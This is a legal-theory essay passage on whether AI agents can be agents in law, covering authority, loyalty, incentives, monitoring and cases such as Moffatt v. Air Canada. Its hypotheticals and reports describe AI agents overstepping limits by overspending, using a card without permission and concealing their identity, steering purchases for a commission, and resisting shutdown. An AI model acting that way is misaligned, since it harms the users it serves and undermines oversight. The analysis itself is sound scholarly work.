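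Control means that the principal can give instructions along the way, judge how the work is going and end the relationship. A principal can generally revoke an agent's authority even after agreeing not to. The need for control makes legal agency narrower than representation in Hobbes's sense, in which an overseer can represent a bridge even though the bridge can't give instructions. Control is never complete. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the Restatement's comment that "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands".

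The agent must consent as well. Nora can't make Ben her agent just by announcing it, and if he agrees, he can later give up the role by telling her.

The definition also calls the relationship "fiduciary", which means that the agent has a duty to act loyally for the principal's benefit. The wording suggests that this duty results from the other elements rather than being one of them, because the fiduciary relationship *arises when* the two parties agree to the arrangement, whether or not they mention loyalty. So if a program owes nobody loyalty, it doesn't follow that an element of agency was missing from the start. We would first have to show that the program can't consent or can't act under someone's control.

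### Actual and apparent authority

An agent has *actual authority* for an act if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has said or shown to the agent, that the principal wants it done. Nearly all instructions are incomplete, and this test allows for that.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an employer who hands an assistant a document at three in the afternoon. It has to reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The employer says it's urgent and picks up the phone. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. The employer didn't mention FedEx or a price, but given the urgency and the lack of any limit, the assistant could reasonably believe the employer would accept the expense. The assistant therefore probably had implied authority,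 which is a kind of actual authority.

*Apparent authority* exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for a principal, and that belief can be traced to something the principal said or did. If Nora tells a travel desk that Ben books all her flights, she gives him apparent authority to book them. If she dismisses him and doesn't tell the desk, his actual authority ends, but his apparent authority can continue until the desk can no longer reasonably rely on it.

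Hobbes left the risk with the third party, who had to find out what the actor's commission covered. Apparent authority moves some of that risk to the principal. This is reasonable because Nora can easily correct an impression she created, while the travel desk cannot know what she told Ben in private.

### Obedience and loyalty

An agent's duties of obedience are to act only within actual authority and to follow the principal's lawful instructions. The duty of loyalty covers much of what the instructions leave out. Under the Restatement, an agent may not take a benefit from a third party in connection with the principal's business, deal with the principal on behalf of the other side, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property or confidential information for anyone else's purposes. The principal can consent to such conduct, but the agent must first disclose the facts that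 would matter to the decision.

An agent can follow instructions and still be disloyal. In another of Desai and Riedl's examples, a user tells an AI agent to buy a phonograph for under $450. It buys a suitable one for $350, although another seller offers the same model for $300. The agent might have chosen the more expensive seller because that seller pays the AI company a commission, or because the seller campaigns against animal cruelty and the system's training favoured such causes. In either case, the agent followed the instruction, but the user paid $50 more than necessary.

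In the animal-cruelty version, nobody is cheating. A human agent might also think the cause worth $50. But the money is her principal's, so if she is loyal, she will tell him about the cheaper seller and let him choose.

The duty of loyalty also saves principals work. Kolt cites the Restatement's explanation that without it, they would need much longer instructions to anticipate every way an agent might take advantage of a gap. Nora, for example, doesn't have to tell Ben not to accept gifts from airlines.

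### The $620 ticket

Suppose Nora tells Ben, her assistant, to spend at most $500 on a flight. Ben carelessly books a nonrefundable one for $620 and asks the airline to bill her, even though an equivalent flight is available for $500.

He had no actual authority to buy this ticket. Nora named a limit, so he couldn't reasonably believe she wanted him to exceed it. If she had said "around $500", he would probably have had authority to pay $520 but not $620.

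Whether she has to pay the airline depends on what she led it to believe. If she had told its booking desk that Ben arranges her travel, and had always paid for what he booked, the airline could reasonably assume that he was authorised to make this booking too. In that case he had apparent authority, and she owes the airline $620 despite her private limit.

She then has a claim against Ben, who broke his duty to stay within his authority, though many employers would not pursue it. She has a ticket that she could have replaced for $500, so the natural measure of her loss is $120. If Ben had paid the airline himself, she would not have to reimburse him for spending she hadn't authorised.

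If Nora had never dealt with the airline, and it had only Ben's word for his authority, she did nothing to cause its mistake. She owes nothing unless she decides to accept the ticket. Ben may have to pay, since an agent who exceeds his authority can become liable for the deal, as Desai and Riedl note. Hobbes would have agreed, because he held that feigned authority binds only the actor.

Ben might also have booked the ticket without saying that he was acting for anyone, which would make Nora an *undisclosed principal*. The airline could then hold Ben to the contract, because as far as it knew, it was dealing only with him. Nora may also be bound despite her $500 limit, because the Restatement bars an undisclosed principal from relying on private instructions that gave the agent less authority than a third party would reasonably have expected.

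### The same ticket, bought by software

Suppose Nora gives the same instruction to an AI agent, and it buys the same $620 ticket through her airline account.

The definition of actual authority refers to what the agent reasonably believes. Some philosophers doubt that a program believes anything, but this part of the test hardly needs a belief, because we can ask what a reasonable assistant would have understood from the same message. Such an assistant would have understood that $620 was too much. Desai and Riedl likewise think simple observation will often show that an AI agent has exceeded its instructions, as when it spends more than a stated maximum.

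Apparent authority fits this case even better, because it depends on Nora's conduct and the airline's belief, not on anything in the program. She connected the program to her account, and the airline received an order through that account. The next section discusses whether the law would apply the rule to something that isn't a person. But the airline could argue more simply that the program is only Nora's tool, so the order was her own, just as it would have been if she had clicked on the wrong fare. On either argument, she probably owes $620.

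The two arguments lead to different conclusions if Nora never gave the program access. Suppose it found a card number saved in her browser and used it. If we treat the program like Ben, Nora did nothing to suggest that it could buy on her card, so its order shouldn't bind her. If we treat it as her tool, we might say that her equipment malfunctioned and that the airline shouldn't bear the cost. It is unclear which comparison is better.

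The claim for $120 clearly disappears, because a program has no money and no wages to lose. Nora would have to claim against the company that provides it, and she might not succeed. Desai and Riedl expect the terms of service for AI agents to disclaim perfect operation, as those for other software do, and they note uncertainty about how well product liability law works for software.

| Who booked, and how | Does Nora owe the airline $620? | Who bears the extra $120? |
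|---|---|---|
| Ben, after Nora told the airline that he books her travel | Yes | Ben, if she claims it from him |
| Ben, with only his own word for his authority | No | Not Nora; Ben can become liable for the deal |
| A program, through an account that Nora connected | Probably | Nora, unless she has a claim against the provider |
| A program, with a card it had no permission to use | Unclear | Unclear, but not the program |

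Nora could have avoided the problem by giving the program a payment card with a $500 limit. Such limits are easier to impose on software than on people. Tamar Frankel, a scholar of fiduciary law whom Kolt quotes, observed that a fiduciary is able to use delegated power for more purposes than he is allowed to. This is why we need authority, which concerns what an agent *may* do. A spending limit instead reduces what the program *can* do, so Nora doesn't have to rely on it to follow her instructions.

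But she can't build every instruction into a card. The program could stay within $500 by booking a flight with two overnight stops. To rule that out without listing every kind of bad itinerary, she needs something that uses its freedom well, which raises the problem of loyalty again.

### What economists mean by an agent

Economists also use the terms "principal" and "agent", but for a different relationship. Kolt names a 1976 paper by Michael Jensen and William Meckling on the theory of the firm as the classic work. In this tradition, a *principal-agent problem* arises when one party delegates work to another whose interests differ from its own. The principal suffers losses because the agent doesn't do exactly what it would like, and spends resources on supervising the agent and designing the arrangement. Jensen and Meckling called these losses and expenses *agency costs*.

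The economic relationship is wider than the legal one. If a homeowner hires a builder, economists can analyse the builder as her agent even though he makes no contracts for her and may owe her no special loyalty. But a daughter who sells her mother's house for her, and wants exactly what her mother wants, is an agent in law yet presents little of the problem that economists study. The economic model requires delegation and differing interests, while the legal relationship requires consent and control and carries a duty of loyalty.

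Much of the difficulty comes from what the principal can't see. Before hiring someone, an employer knows less about the candidate's ability than the candidate does. Afterwards, she may be unable to tell whether bad results came from laziness or bad luck. The usual remedy is to pay for results.

Suppose an agent can work hard or not, and the principal can't observe which. Hard work costs the agent 10, measured in money, and raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8. The principal offers a bonus *b* for success, on top of a fixed salary. If the agent works hard, he expects 0.8*b* − 10 in addition to his salary, and if he doesn't, he expects 0.5*b*. An agent who cares only about money and effort will work hard if

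$$0.8b - 10 \geq 0.5b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b \geq \frac{10}{0.8 - 0.5} \approx 33.3$$

The bonus has to be more than three times the cost of the effort because effort raises the chance of success by only 0.3. Without the effort, the agent would still receive the bonus half the time.

At the minimum bonus, the principal expects to pay 0.8 × 33.3, or about 26.7, for effort that costs the agent 10. If she could see whether he worked hard, and his salary already made the job worth taking, she could pay him 10 to work hard. Suppose success is worth 60 to her. Hard work then raises her expected gain by 0.3 × 60 = 18, which is more than the effort costs but less than the 26.7 she would have to pay. She therefore does better to offer no bonus and accept the lower chance of success. The potential benefit of hard work is lost, although neither has broken a promise or disobeyed an instruction.

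### If the agent doesn't want money

The calculation assumes that the agent values the bonus. If he values each dollar of it only a tenth as much, the condition becomes 0.3 × 0.1 × *b* ≥ 10, and the bonus must be at least 333. If he doesn't value it at all, the left-hand side is zero and no bonus is large enough.

For this reason, Kolt thinks that ordinary incentives won't work on AI agents. He quotes Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that "robots don't necessarily care about money" and will maximise whatever people program them to maximise. The philosopher Matthew Oliver pointed out that programming an AI agent to want money of its own would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control. The agent would then have a reason to take the airline's commission.

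A system that doesn't want money may not mind effort either. If so, the cost of 10 disappears along with the bonus, and the system needs no payment to do its best. Kolt argues that the difficulty with AI agents is often competence, not motivation. If a program succeeds only half the time because it misreads unfamiliar airline websites, better training might raise that rate to 0.8, but payment won't. Training rewards aren't wages, since the finished system need not be pursuing them.

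The principal-agent model may fit the company that runs the AI agent better than it fits the program. The company values money, and it has to pay for the extra computing time that a more thorough search for flights uses. If Nora can't tell a thorough search from a hasty one, she is in the position of the principal in the example, and the company is the agent who may save effort. So there can be a principal-agent problem between a program's user and its provider even if the program has no interests.

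### Monitoring and enforcement

Kolt makes a wider argument about how people control agents. Besides incentives, they use monitoring, such as supervision and audits, and enforcement, such as dismissal and damages. He thinks AI agents weaken both monitoring and enforcement.

A person can't easily follow a system that works much faster and at a much larger scale than she does, and she may be unable to judge its work. Kolt cites Rebecca Crootof and two colleagues, who observe that it is odd to rely on humans to monitor systems designed to improve on human performance. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they may fail in the same ways. Monitoring also only reveals problems, and someone still has to correct them.

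Enforcement against a human agent works partly by deterrence. Ben will be more careful next time because he doesn't want to lose $120, his job or his reputation. Kolt argues that fines, prison and disgrace would not obviously deter a system that doesn't value money, freedom or other people's opinion. Giving it a desire for freedom would make things worse, because it would then have a motive to resist being shut down. Even without resistance, shutting it down may be disruptive if a hospital or a bank depends on it.

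Desai and Riedl agree that penalties don't discipline software, but they think Kolt looks for solutions in the wrong place. We can control programs by technical means that would be impossible or intolerable with people. An AI agent can buy from an online shop only through that shop's systems, which can require proof of identity, check payment and refuse an order. Its developers can test it repeatedly and record what it does. They can also build it so that it can hardly avoid reporting to its user.

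Desai and Riedl are right that these controls are stronger than a threat of damages when we can state exactly what to prevent. A card limit stops a $620 purchase, whereas Ben's fear of a reprimand might not. The controls help less with an AI agent that can do nearly anything a person can do at a keyboard. Desai and Riedl say that OpenClaw, an AI agent with direct access to its user's computer, can get around barriers that depend on it not knowing about other services, but they reply that it would still face requirements such as authentication. Their argument therefore depends on how reliably AI agents stay within such limits, and a later section discusses cases in which they didn't.

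Kolt's argument also has limited effect on the definition of agency, because it shows only that some ways of making agents loyal won't work on software. Someone who never needs deterring, because she has no wish to cheat, is still an agent. An AI system that reliably acted for its user without any incentive would be easier to employ than most people, and its lack of incentives would not stop it from being an agent.

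### Whose instructions come first

Several parties usually give an AI agent instructions. One company trains the model, another may build a product with it, and a user types the request. Desai and Riedl describe how OpenAI ranked these parties in its February 2025 Model Spec, which set out how its models should behave. Under the spec's "chain of command", a model should follow the platform's instructions first, then the product developer's, and then the user's.

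In one of the document's examples, the developer of an assistant for a fictional shop called Acme has told it to steer customers back to Acme's products if they ask about other shops. When a user asks whether it can sell her a competitor's product, the approved reply is that it can't but can tell her about similar products from Acme. Desai and Riedl conclude that if this assistant were an AI agent, it would legally be Acme's agent, not the user's. They warn that ranking the developer above the user in this way can conflict with loyalty to users, especially if the developer's instructions are secret.

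The Acme assistant doesn't seem disloyal to the customer. A human shop assistant would say the same, and nobody thinks he represents the customers he serves. But there is a problem if a company markets a system as *your* shopping agent and gives it Acme's instructions, because the user then believes she is the principal when the system is working for the seller.

Obedience is also distinct from loyalty. A ranking of instructions determines whom the system obeys when two parties disagree, but not whose benefit it acts for. In human organisations, these are often different people. An employee of a travel agency takes orders from her manager, who can overrule a client about how she does her work. But the agency may still owe the client loyalty, in which case the manager can't properly tell the employee to book worse flights to earn a commission. Similarly, a user could come third in the order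 of command and still be the person the system serves, provided that those above her may not use their position against her.

The law also allows one agent to act for two principals in the same transaction. Under the Restatement, the agent must tell each of them about the other, disclose whatever would reasonably affect their judgment, and deal fairly with both. This suggests that an AI agent serving both a shop and a customer should at least reveal that it has two principals.

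Commercial pressure makes this a practical concern. Desai and Riedl mention a report that the AI shopping service Daydream receives a 20% commission on sales. They propose that developers train AI agents to be loyal and to disclose whom they act for, in addition to the usual aims of being helpful, harmless and honest. If a user wants a phonograph within her budget, finding one is enough to be helpful, but loyalty also requires telling her about a seller who charges $50 less.

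### Third parties

Computer scientists usually describe an agent and its environment, or a system and its user. Desai and Riedl note that this omits the third party with whom the agent deals, who is central in law. If principals could keep their agents' good bargains and disown the bad ones, nobody would want to deal with an agent. The rules about apparent authority exist partly to stop principals from doing this.

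Other rules encourage agents to reveal whom they represent. If an agent buys something and the seller doesn't know who the principal is, or that there is one, the agent becomes a party to the contract along with the principal. The agent can avoid this by naming the principal. The rule also gives the seller someone to sue while the principal is unknown.

With software, both benefits are lost. The risk of becoming a party to the contract doesn't deter a program, and a seller would gain nothing from suing it. Desai and Riedl think online commerce already provides much of the same benefit, because a seller can check who holds the account and whether the card is valid. That is true of an ordinary ticket purchase, but it is less reassuring if two AI agents negotiate a contract by email and one doesn't name the company it acts for.

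Desai and Riedl read agency law as not requiring anyone to disclose that an AI agent is acting. But a third party may care what sort of representative it is dealing with, as well as who will pay. In March 2026, for example, a judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, whose shopping agent had been using Amazon's site while concealing what it was. The ruling concerned a law against computer fraud, not agency law.

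### Consent and control in function

Some of the elements of agency depend on the principal, so software poses no special difficulty for them. Nora can show that she wants a program to act for her as easily as she can show that she wants Ben to. A program can also act on her behalf in the ordinary sense if it chooses flights to suit her rather than the airline.

She can also control the system, in some ways better than she controls Ben. She can read a record of its actions, interrupt it and withdraw its access to her accounts. But she usually shares this control with the company that runs it, which can alter the system without asking her, so we might wonder whose assistant it is.

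Consent is a much harder condition for software to meet. Desai and Riedl hold that software can't have a consensual relationship with a human being, because people build it and set it to work without its agreement. A program may print "I'll book that for you", but the fact that a person would express consent with those words doesn't show that the program consents.

The principal learns from an agent's consent that someone has taken on the task, so she can stop worrying about it. A program can give her the same assurance by accepting some tasks and declining others, if its acceptance is a good sign that it will do the work. Consent also protects the agent, since the law shouldn't impose an agent's duties on someone who never accepted them. A program needs this protection only if it has interests that a duty could harm, and pretended consent wouldn't then provide it. Whether a program has such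 interests is a question about its moral status, which the law of agency can't settle.

A similar distinction applies to fiduciary duty. A program can behave loyally by looking for the best price and keeping its user's information private, but to owe loyalty it would have to be answerable for failing. In the case of the $620 ticket, nobody could make the program answer for anything.

A travel company could supply the missing elements by agreeing to act as Nora's agent and using software to do the work, much as a human agent uses a telephone. The company can consent, owe her loyalty and pay her $120. This arrangement fits the existing rules without any claim about what the software is. But the company must accept the role, and a company that describes its product as acting "on your behalf" may not have meant to take on an agent's duties.

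### Representatives and tools

Kolt thinks that software no longer fits its old description as a tool, like the telephone, rather than a representative. Legal writers used to hold that view firmly. Kolt cites a 2006 article by Deborah DeMott, the law professor who served as Reporter for the Restatement, which compared AI agents to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. He also quotes Anthony Bellia, who wrote that bots do what they are programmed to do without exercising judgment.

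The proposed difference between an AI agent and a fax machine is discretion. A fax machine sends whatever page its user feeds into it. Kolt takes an example from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which someone tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. The system has to decide for itself what to sell, to whom and how to advertise it. The Restatement's comments describe a human agent's job in much the same way. An agent must interpret the principal's words and reasonably infer what the principal wants.

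The principal must leave something open for the agent to decide, and the agent must decide it in light of the principal's purpose. If Nora tells a program to pick one of ten flights at random, it settles which flight she takes but exercises no discretion on her behalf. Rejecting a cheap flight because it lands after her conference has begun would be a choice made in light of her purpose.

Even a representative with almost no discretion has to notice when the instructions have stopped serving their purpose. Suppose Nora sends Ben to a meeting with instructions to vote yes on a single motion and do nothing else. Just before the vote, the chairman changes the motion so that it proposes the opposite. If Nora had faxed her vote, it would still be a yes, but Ben should realise that she wouldn't want him to vote for the new motion. Under the Restatement, an agent's actual authority ends when circumstances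 change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree.

This gives us a practical test for software. Suppose Nora asks a program on Monday to buy her ticket on Friday, when the price usually falls, and on Wednesday the organisers email her that the conference is cancelled. A scheduled payment would still go through. An AI agent that reads her email might stop and ask whether she still wants to go. If it does this reliably, and in situations nobody prepared it for, it really differs from the scheduled payment, and it is natural to say that it is acting for her.

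Discretion distinguishes a representative from a tool, but people who aren't representatives use it too. A surgeon uses a great deal of it for her patient's benefit, though she doesn't make contracts in his name, and a thief with Nora's card decides for himself what to buy. Consent, control and authority distinguish a representative from a surgeon or a thief.

The test also shows how much purpose a representative needs. A program that stops when the conference is cancelled has to keep track of what its instruction was for, not just follow the words, and change its behaviour accordingly. That makes it goal-directed, but it doesn't need a goal that matters to it in the way sugar matters to a bacterium. It may be a better representative without one, since it would have no interests of its own to put ahead of the principal's.

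Desai and Riedl would resist the conclusion that such a program is an agent in the legal sense. They say software extends what we can do, while a legal agent extends the principal's legal personality, and they fear that companies will blame their "agents" to escape liability. That is a good reason not to decide liability by whether we call the program an agent. But it doesn't show that the program is *only* a tool, because people can be tools as well. In a later passage of *Leviathan*, included in a Pomona College handout, Hobbes says that when someone breaks the law on another's authority, the author may not accuse him, because he was only the author's "instrument", but an injured third person may accuse them both. The same man is therefore an instrument to the author and an offender to the injured person, and his discretion doesn't make him any less the author's instrument. A program could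 be an instrument in this sense, but an injured third party who accused it would get no further than Nora did with her claim for $120.

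## Whether only a person can act as another's agent

Under the Restatement, the program that bought Nora's $620 ticket was not her agent. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between two *persons*, and a program isn't a person in law. Many lawyers agree with this rule and think that calling software an agent only causes confusion. Others reply that the law has long allowed the acts of non-persons to bind people, and that it can do the same with AI agents without first deciding what they are.

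### The Restatement's definition of a person

In *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, Powell, a law student, sets out the rule that only a person can act as an agent in order to argue for changing it. Section 1.04 of the Restatement recognises four kinds of person: individuals, organisations with the legal capacity to hold rights and incur obligations, governments, and any other entity with that capacity. In the official comment, the drafters excluded animals and inanimate objects and wrote that "a computer program is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". They added that programs are at present "instrumentalities" of the people who use them, meaning things that people use to change their own legal position. If a program malfunctions, even unexpectedly, its user is in the same position as the user of any other faulty instrument.

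The drafters didn't exclude programs for lack of a purpose. Their notes cite one court that treated a dog as a weapon and another that held that nobody can sue a dog. But they quote the philosopher Charles Taylor, who wrote that a cat stalking a bird has purposes of its own, whatever an observer thinks. So the drafters apparently accepted that a cat has purposes and still denied that it could be an agent. A company can be an agent because it can hold rights and owe debts.

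The rule therefore requires legal personhood, not moral personhood, and a legislature could confer it on a program by statute. Powell thinks the law should recognise some programs as persons. He argues that the drafters had in mind *automated* programs, which follow fixed instructions in predictable settings, whereas *autonomous* systems such as self-driving cars can cope with events nobody planned for. He also points out that "at present" leaves room for change. Even so, greater autonomy wouldn't be enough under the current rule, because the cat is already autonomous in Powell's sense and still can't be an agent.

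Powell also describes an indirect route proposed by the law professor Shawn Bayern. Someone sets up a limited liability company with no human members and puts a program in control of it. This arrangement satisfies the Restatement because the company is a legal person and could agree to be Nora's agent. But the company can agree only if something the program does counts as the company's act, so we still have to explain how a program's acts become somebody else's.

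### DeMott's argument

In *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026), Deborah DeMott, the Restatement's Reporter, denies that AI agents are agents in law. She regards an AI agent as an instrument that a developer creates and a user deploys, and as "not the common law agent of either", however independently it operates. Mik reviews DeMott's paper in *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026).

As Mik presents it, DeMott's argument has three parts:

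- *Consent.* Agency is a continuing relationship to which both parties agree.
- *Duty.* The agent is a fiduciary and must act loyally under the principal's control.
- *Liability.* The agent is liable for losses it causes to the principal or to third parties, so it must have assets of its own.

The last requirement is too strong if taken literally. Ben is still Nora's agent after he spends his last dollar. A court can still order him to pay her, and she can collect when he next has money. He only needs to be able to owe her something. A program can't owe anything, however much money passes through it, because the law treats that money as someone else's.

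On this view, an agent takes on duties by consenting, and liability gives those duties legal force. If an agent is by definition someone who has taken on such duties, a program can't be one under present law, even if it reliably finds the cheapest flight.

Adrian McCullagh reaches the same conclusion for the United Kingdom, Australia and the United States. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), he considers "AI agent" a technological label rather than an accurate legal description. He argues that because AI systems lack legal personality, they can't give legal assent, take on fiduciary obligations, hold property or bear responsibility in their own right.

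These incapacities don't all have the same remedy. A legislature could pass a statute letting a program hold property, but that wouldn't make the program understand what it was agreeing to. A company is a legal person, but it relies on human beings for that understanding. So even if a program became a legal person, we could still ask whether it had really consented to anything.

McCullagh also finds that when an intruder takes control of an AI system and causes a loss, developers and deployers are ordinarily liable only if their own conduct, such as poor security, contributed to the risk. Even then, the intruder's crime may break the chain of causation. He concludes that victims may be left without a remedy, and supports considering strict liability (liability without fault) or compulsory insurance. So denying that programs are agents doesn't ensure that somebody else will pay for the harm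 they do.

### The danger of borrowing only some of the rules

DeMott warns that using agency law selectively as an analogy risks "unmooring legal terminology from the doctrinal specifics that anchor its meaning". Kolt uses agency law as a framework for governing AI agents. Desai and Riedl use it more cautiously, as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet.

The $620 ticket shows how borrowing only some of the rules of agency can do harm. When Ben exceeds his authority and Nora isn't bound, the airline may be able to recover from Ben. Suppose a company's AI agent makes a bad deal, and the company invokes the rule that an agent's unauthorised acts don't bind the principal. The other party can't recover from the program. It is worse off than if it had dealt with a human agent, because the rule that limits the company's liability applies without the rule that would make the agent liable.

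*Machines Without Principals* extends this reasoning to HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The paper argues that HAL became the agent of no one when it defied its instructions, because under any conventional understanding of the law, an agent that pursues its own course against its principal's orders is no longer an agent. If this were the only consideration, a company's legal position would improve as its system became more disobedient.

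California has ruled out one version of this defence. Under a statute known as AB 316, the law firm Jones Walker explains, defendants in civil cases who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation, foreseeability and their share of the fault, and the statute doesn't make them liable without fault.

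Borrowing more of the rules would also have surprising effects. The law generally treats a principal as knowing whatever her agent knows that is relevant to the agent's work. Suppose Nora's program reads an email warning that a hotel's lift is broken, and then books her a room on the ninth floor. If the rule applied, she might be unable to complain that the hotel hadn't told her. A company could likewise be treated as knowing every relevant fact in the millions of messages its AI agents read.

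DeMott thinks this rule could simplify litigation, since it is hard to prove what the user of an opaque system knew. Mik is more doubtful, because the rule was made for knowledge in human brains, and it is hard to extract what a neural network has stored in its parameters. Mik's objection is weaker for the email about the lift, which would appear in a record of what the program read. It seems fairer to treat Nora as knowing what her program read while working for her than as knowing everything in its training data.

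### What the other party sees

DeMott thinks agency law could still provide a basis for liability, through apparent authority, when someone presents a tool to third parties as able to deal on that person's behalf. A company then couldn't escape liability by pointing to instructions that the customer never saw.

Mik makes two objections. First, if the software is a tool, its user is responsible anyway, so apparent authority adds nothing. Second, apparent authority requires the third party to think that two parties are involved, an agent and a principal. Mik doubts that someone who uses a shopping bot on Amazon's website thinks of the bot as separate from Amazon. The doctrine would be even harder to apply to software the customer never notices, or to a deal between two AI agents.

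The second objection depends on the setting. If a hotel receives an email from "Nora's AI assistant", it has good reason to distinguish Nora from the assistant. It may wonder whether she has allowed the assistant to pay for a suite, just as it might wonder whether she has allowed Ben to. Mik is probably right about the bot on Amazon's own website, but not about every AI agent that someone uses to deal with strangers.

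The first objection is stronger, but it doesn't tell us how far the user's responsibility extends. Suppose the hotel's booking system offers Nora its best suite for $1. Under apparent authority, she could hold the hotel to this price only if she reasonably believed that the system had authority to offer it. A court that treats the system as a tool may not need apparent authority, but it does need some other limit, such as the rule that a party can't take advantage of what it knows is a mistake.

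### The chatbot and the bereavement fare

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia decided who was responsible for what a chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after his grandmother's death. The chatbot on the airline's website told him he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if he had already travelled. In fact, the airline didn't give the discount after travel, as stated on a page linked in the chatbot's answer, and Air Canada refused to pay.

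Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions and called the suggestion remarkable. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

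The case supports Mik's view that people may see only one party. But the airline's argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been an employee, because a business is generally responsible for what its staff tell customers in the course of their work. Moffatt would probably have won on either view, so the decision doesn't show which is correct. It also came from a small-claims tribunal, and the chatbot had only given information, not made a contract or spent money.

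### When the agent is the company that sells the software

The agency question in *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in California, is about a software company, not its software. Workday sells employers software that screens job applicants. Derek Mobley alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform without success, and that the screening discriminated against him by race, age and disability. Federal discrimination laws apply to employers and to their agents. In 2024, the court allowed Mobley's claims to proceed on the theory that Workday was an agent of the employers that used its platform.

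The employers' alleged agent in the Workday case was Workday itself, a company that people can sue and that has money to pay damages. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, a law firm's guide, instead describes the court as reasoning that Workday's *tools* could be the agent. The confusion is understandable, because the judge also wrote that the discrimination laws don't distinguish between delegating a task to an automated agent and to a live human one. That explains why Workday couldn't escape liability merely by using software, but it doesn't make the software a defendant.

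In 2025, the court preliminarily allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants as well. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated. The case shows why it can matter that an agent is a person. Mobley used the law of agency to sue the agent, Workday, whereas Moffatt only needed to hold the company that ran the chatbot liable.

### Enslaved people in Roman law

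Roman law provides the best-known evidence that someone can bind another without being a full legal person. Enslaved people ran shops, captained ships and lent money. They could not own property or sue in the ordinary courts, and anything they acquired belonged to their owners. The jurist Gaius stated the older rule that a slave could make an owner's position better but not worse. Under that rule alone, few people would have wanted to deal with a slave on credit.

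The praetor, the magistrate who oversaw civil cases, therefore allowed creditors to sue the owner in certain situations.

| Situation | What the creditor could claim from the owner |
|---|---|
| The owner had authorised the particular deal | The whole debt |
| The owner had put the slave in charge of a shop or ship, and the deal was part of that business | The whole debt |
| The slave managed a fund that the owner had set aside, called a *peculium* | Up to the value of the fund, after deducting what the slave owed the owner |
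| The owner had benefited from the deal | Up to the value of the benefit |

These rules would give different results for Nora's ticket. If she had put the program in charge of her travel, she might owe the whole $620. If she had only given it a card with $500 on it, like a *peculium*, she would owe at most $500. She would also owe at most $500 if her liability depended on what she gained, since an equivalent flight would have cost her $500.

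Owners could also limit a manager's authority by putting up a notice. According to the jurist Ulpian, the notice had to be outside the shop, in clear letters readable from the ground, and in Greek or Latin depending on the place. This resembles the rule that Nora's private instructions don't protect her from an airline that doesn't know about them.

The Roman example shows that the law can attribute a transaction to one party even if the one who made it isn't a full legal person. But it doesn't show that a mind is unnecessary, because enslaved people were human beings who understood their bargains. Roman law wronged them by denying them a status that it could have given them. It also held them responsible in some ways; if a slave wrongfully damaged someone's property, the owner had to pay or hand the slave over. A program, by contrast, may not understand anything, and nobody can punish it.

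### Electronic agents and automated contracts

Modern statutes attribute a program's transactions to people more directly. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start actions or respond to messages without a human reviewing them. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or read the terms.

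E-SIGN, a federal statute of 2000, also accepts contracts that electronic agents form, provided that the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that under these statutes, the decision to use a program for transactions supplies the intention that a contract needs.

That works for the account Nora connected to her program, but not for the card it found in her browser, because she never decided that it could use that card. The condition in E-SIGN doesn't help, because the question is whether the purchase is attributable to her. The official comments to the 1999 act call an electronic agent a tool of the person who uses it, so the phrase "electronic agent" doesn't show that the legislators regarded programs as representatives.

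The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) avoided the word "agent" in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which countries can adopt as legislation, and used "automated systems" instead. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the Model Law attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. It also proposes an exception under which the other party can't rely on an action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. Under this exception, Nora couldn't insist on the suite for $1.

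The Model Law therefore provides much of the protection of apparent authority without requiring an agent. It protects people who rely on an automated system in good faith but not those who exploit an obvious error.

### Attribution without personhood

Some writers want to apply agency law itself to programs. In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), the philosopher Samir Chopra and the lawyer Laurence White drew on the Roman comparison to argue that the law could treat a suitably sophisticated program as a legal agent without making it a legal person. Their proposal would protect the people who use programs and the people who deal with them, without necessarily giving the programs any rights.

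One advantage of Chopra and White's proposal is that if a program is an agent, its user is bound only by what she authorised or appeared to authorise. If it were only a tool, we might think that she is bound by whatever it does. But this limit also creates the danger that DeMott identified, because when a program exceeds its authority, the third party has no agent to sue. The proposal therefore also needs a rule about who bears the loss in such cases.

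Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin address a different problem in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Liability often depends on what someone intended or knew. For example, a public figure in the United States who sues for defamation has to prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If programs have no intentions or knowledge, a company might escape liability by replacing its writers with software.

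Ayres and Balkin describe two ways the law already deals with parties that lack human intentions. It can ascribe intentions to them, for instance by presuming that they intend the foreseeable results of their actions. Or it can ignore intention and hold them to a standard of behaviour, usually reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin would apply such standards to the people and companies that design and use AI programs. They call the programs "agents" because the programs act on behalf of others and create risks, not because they owe duties to anyone.

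### Status, attribution and governance

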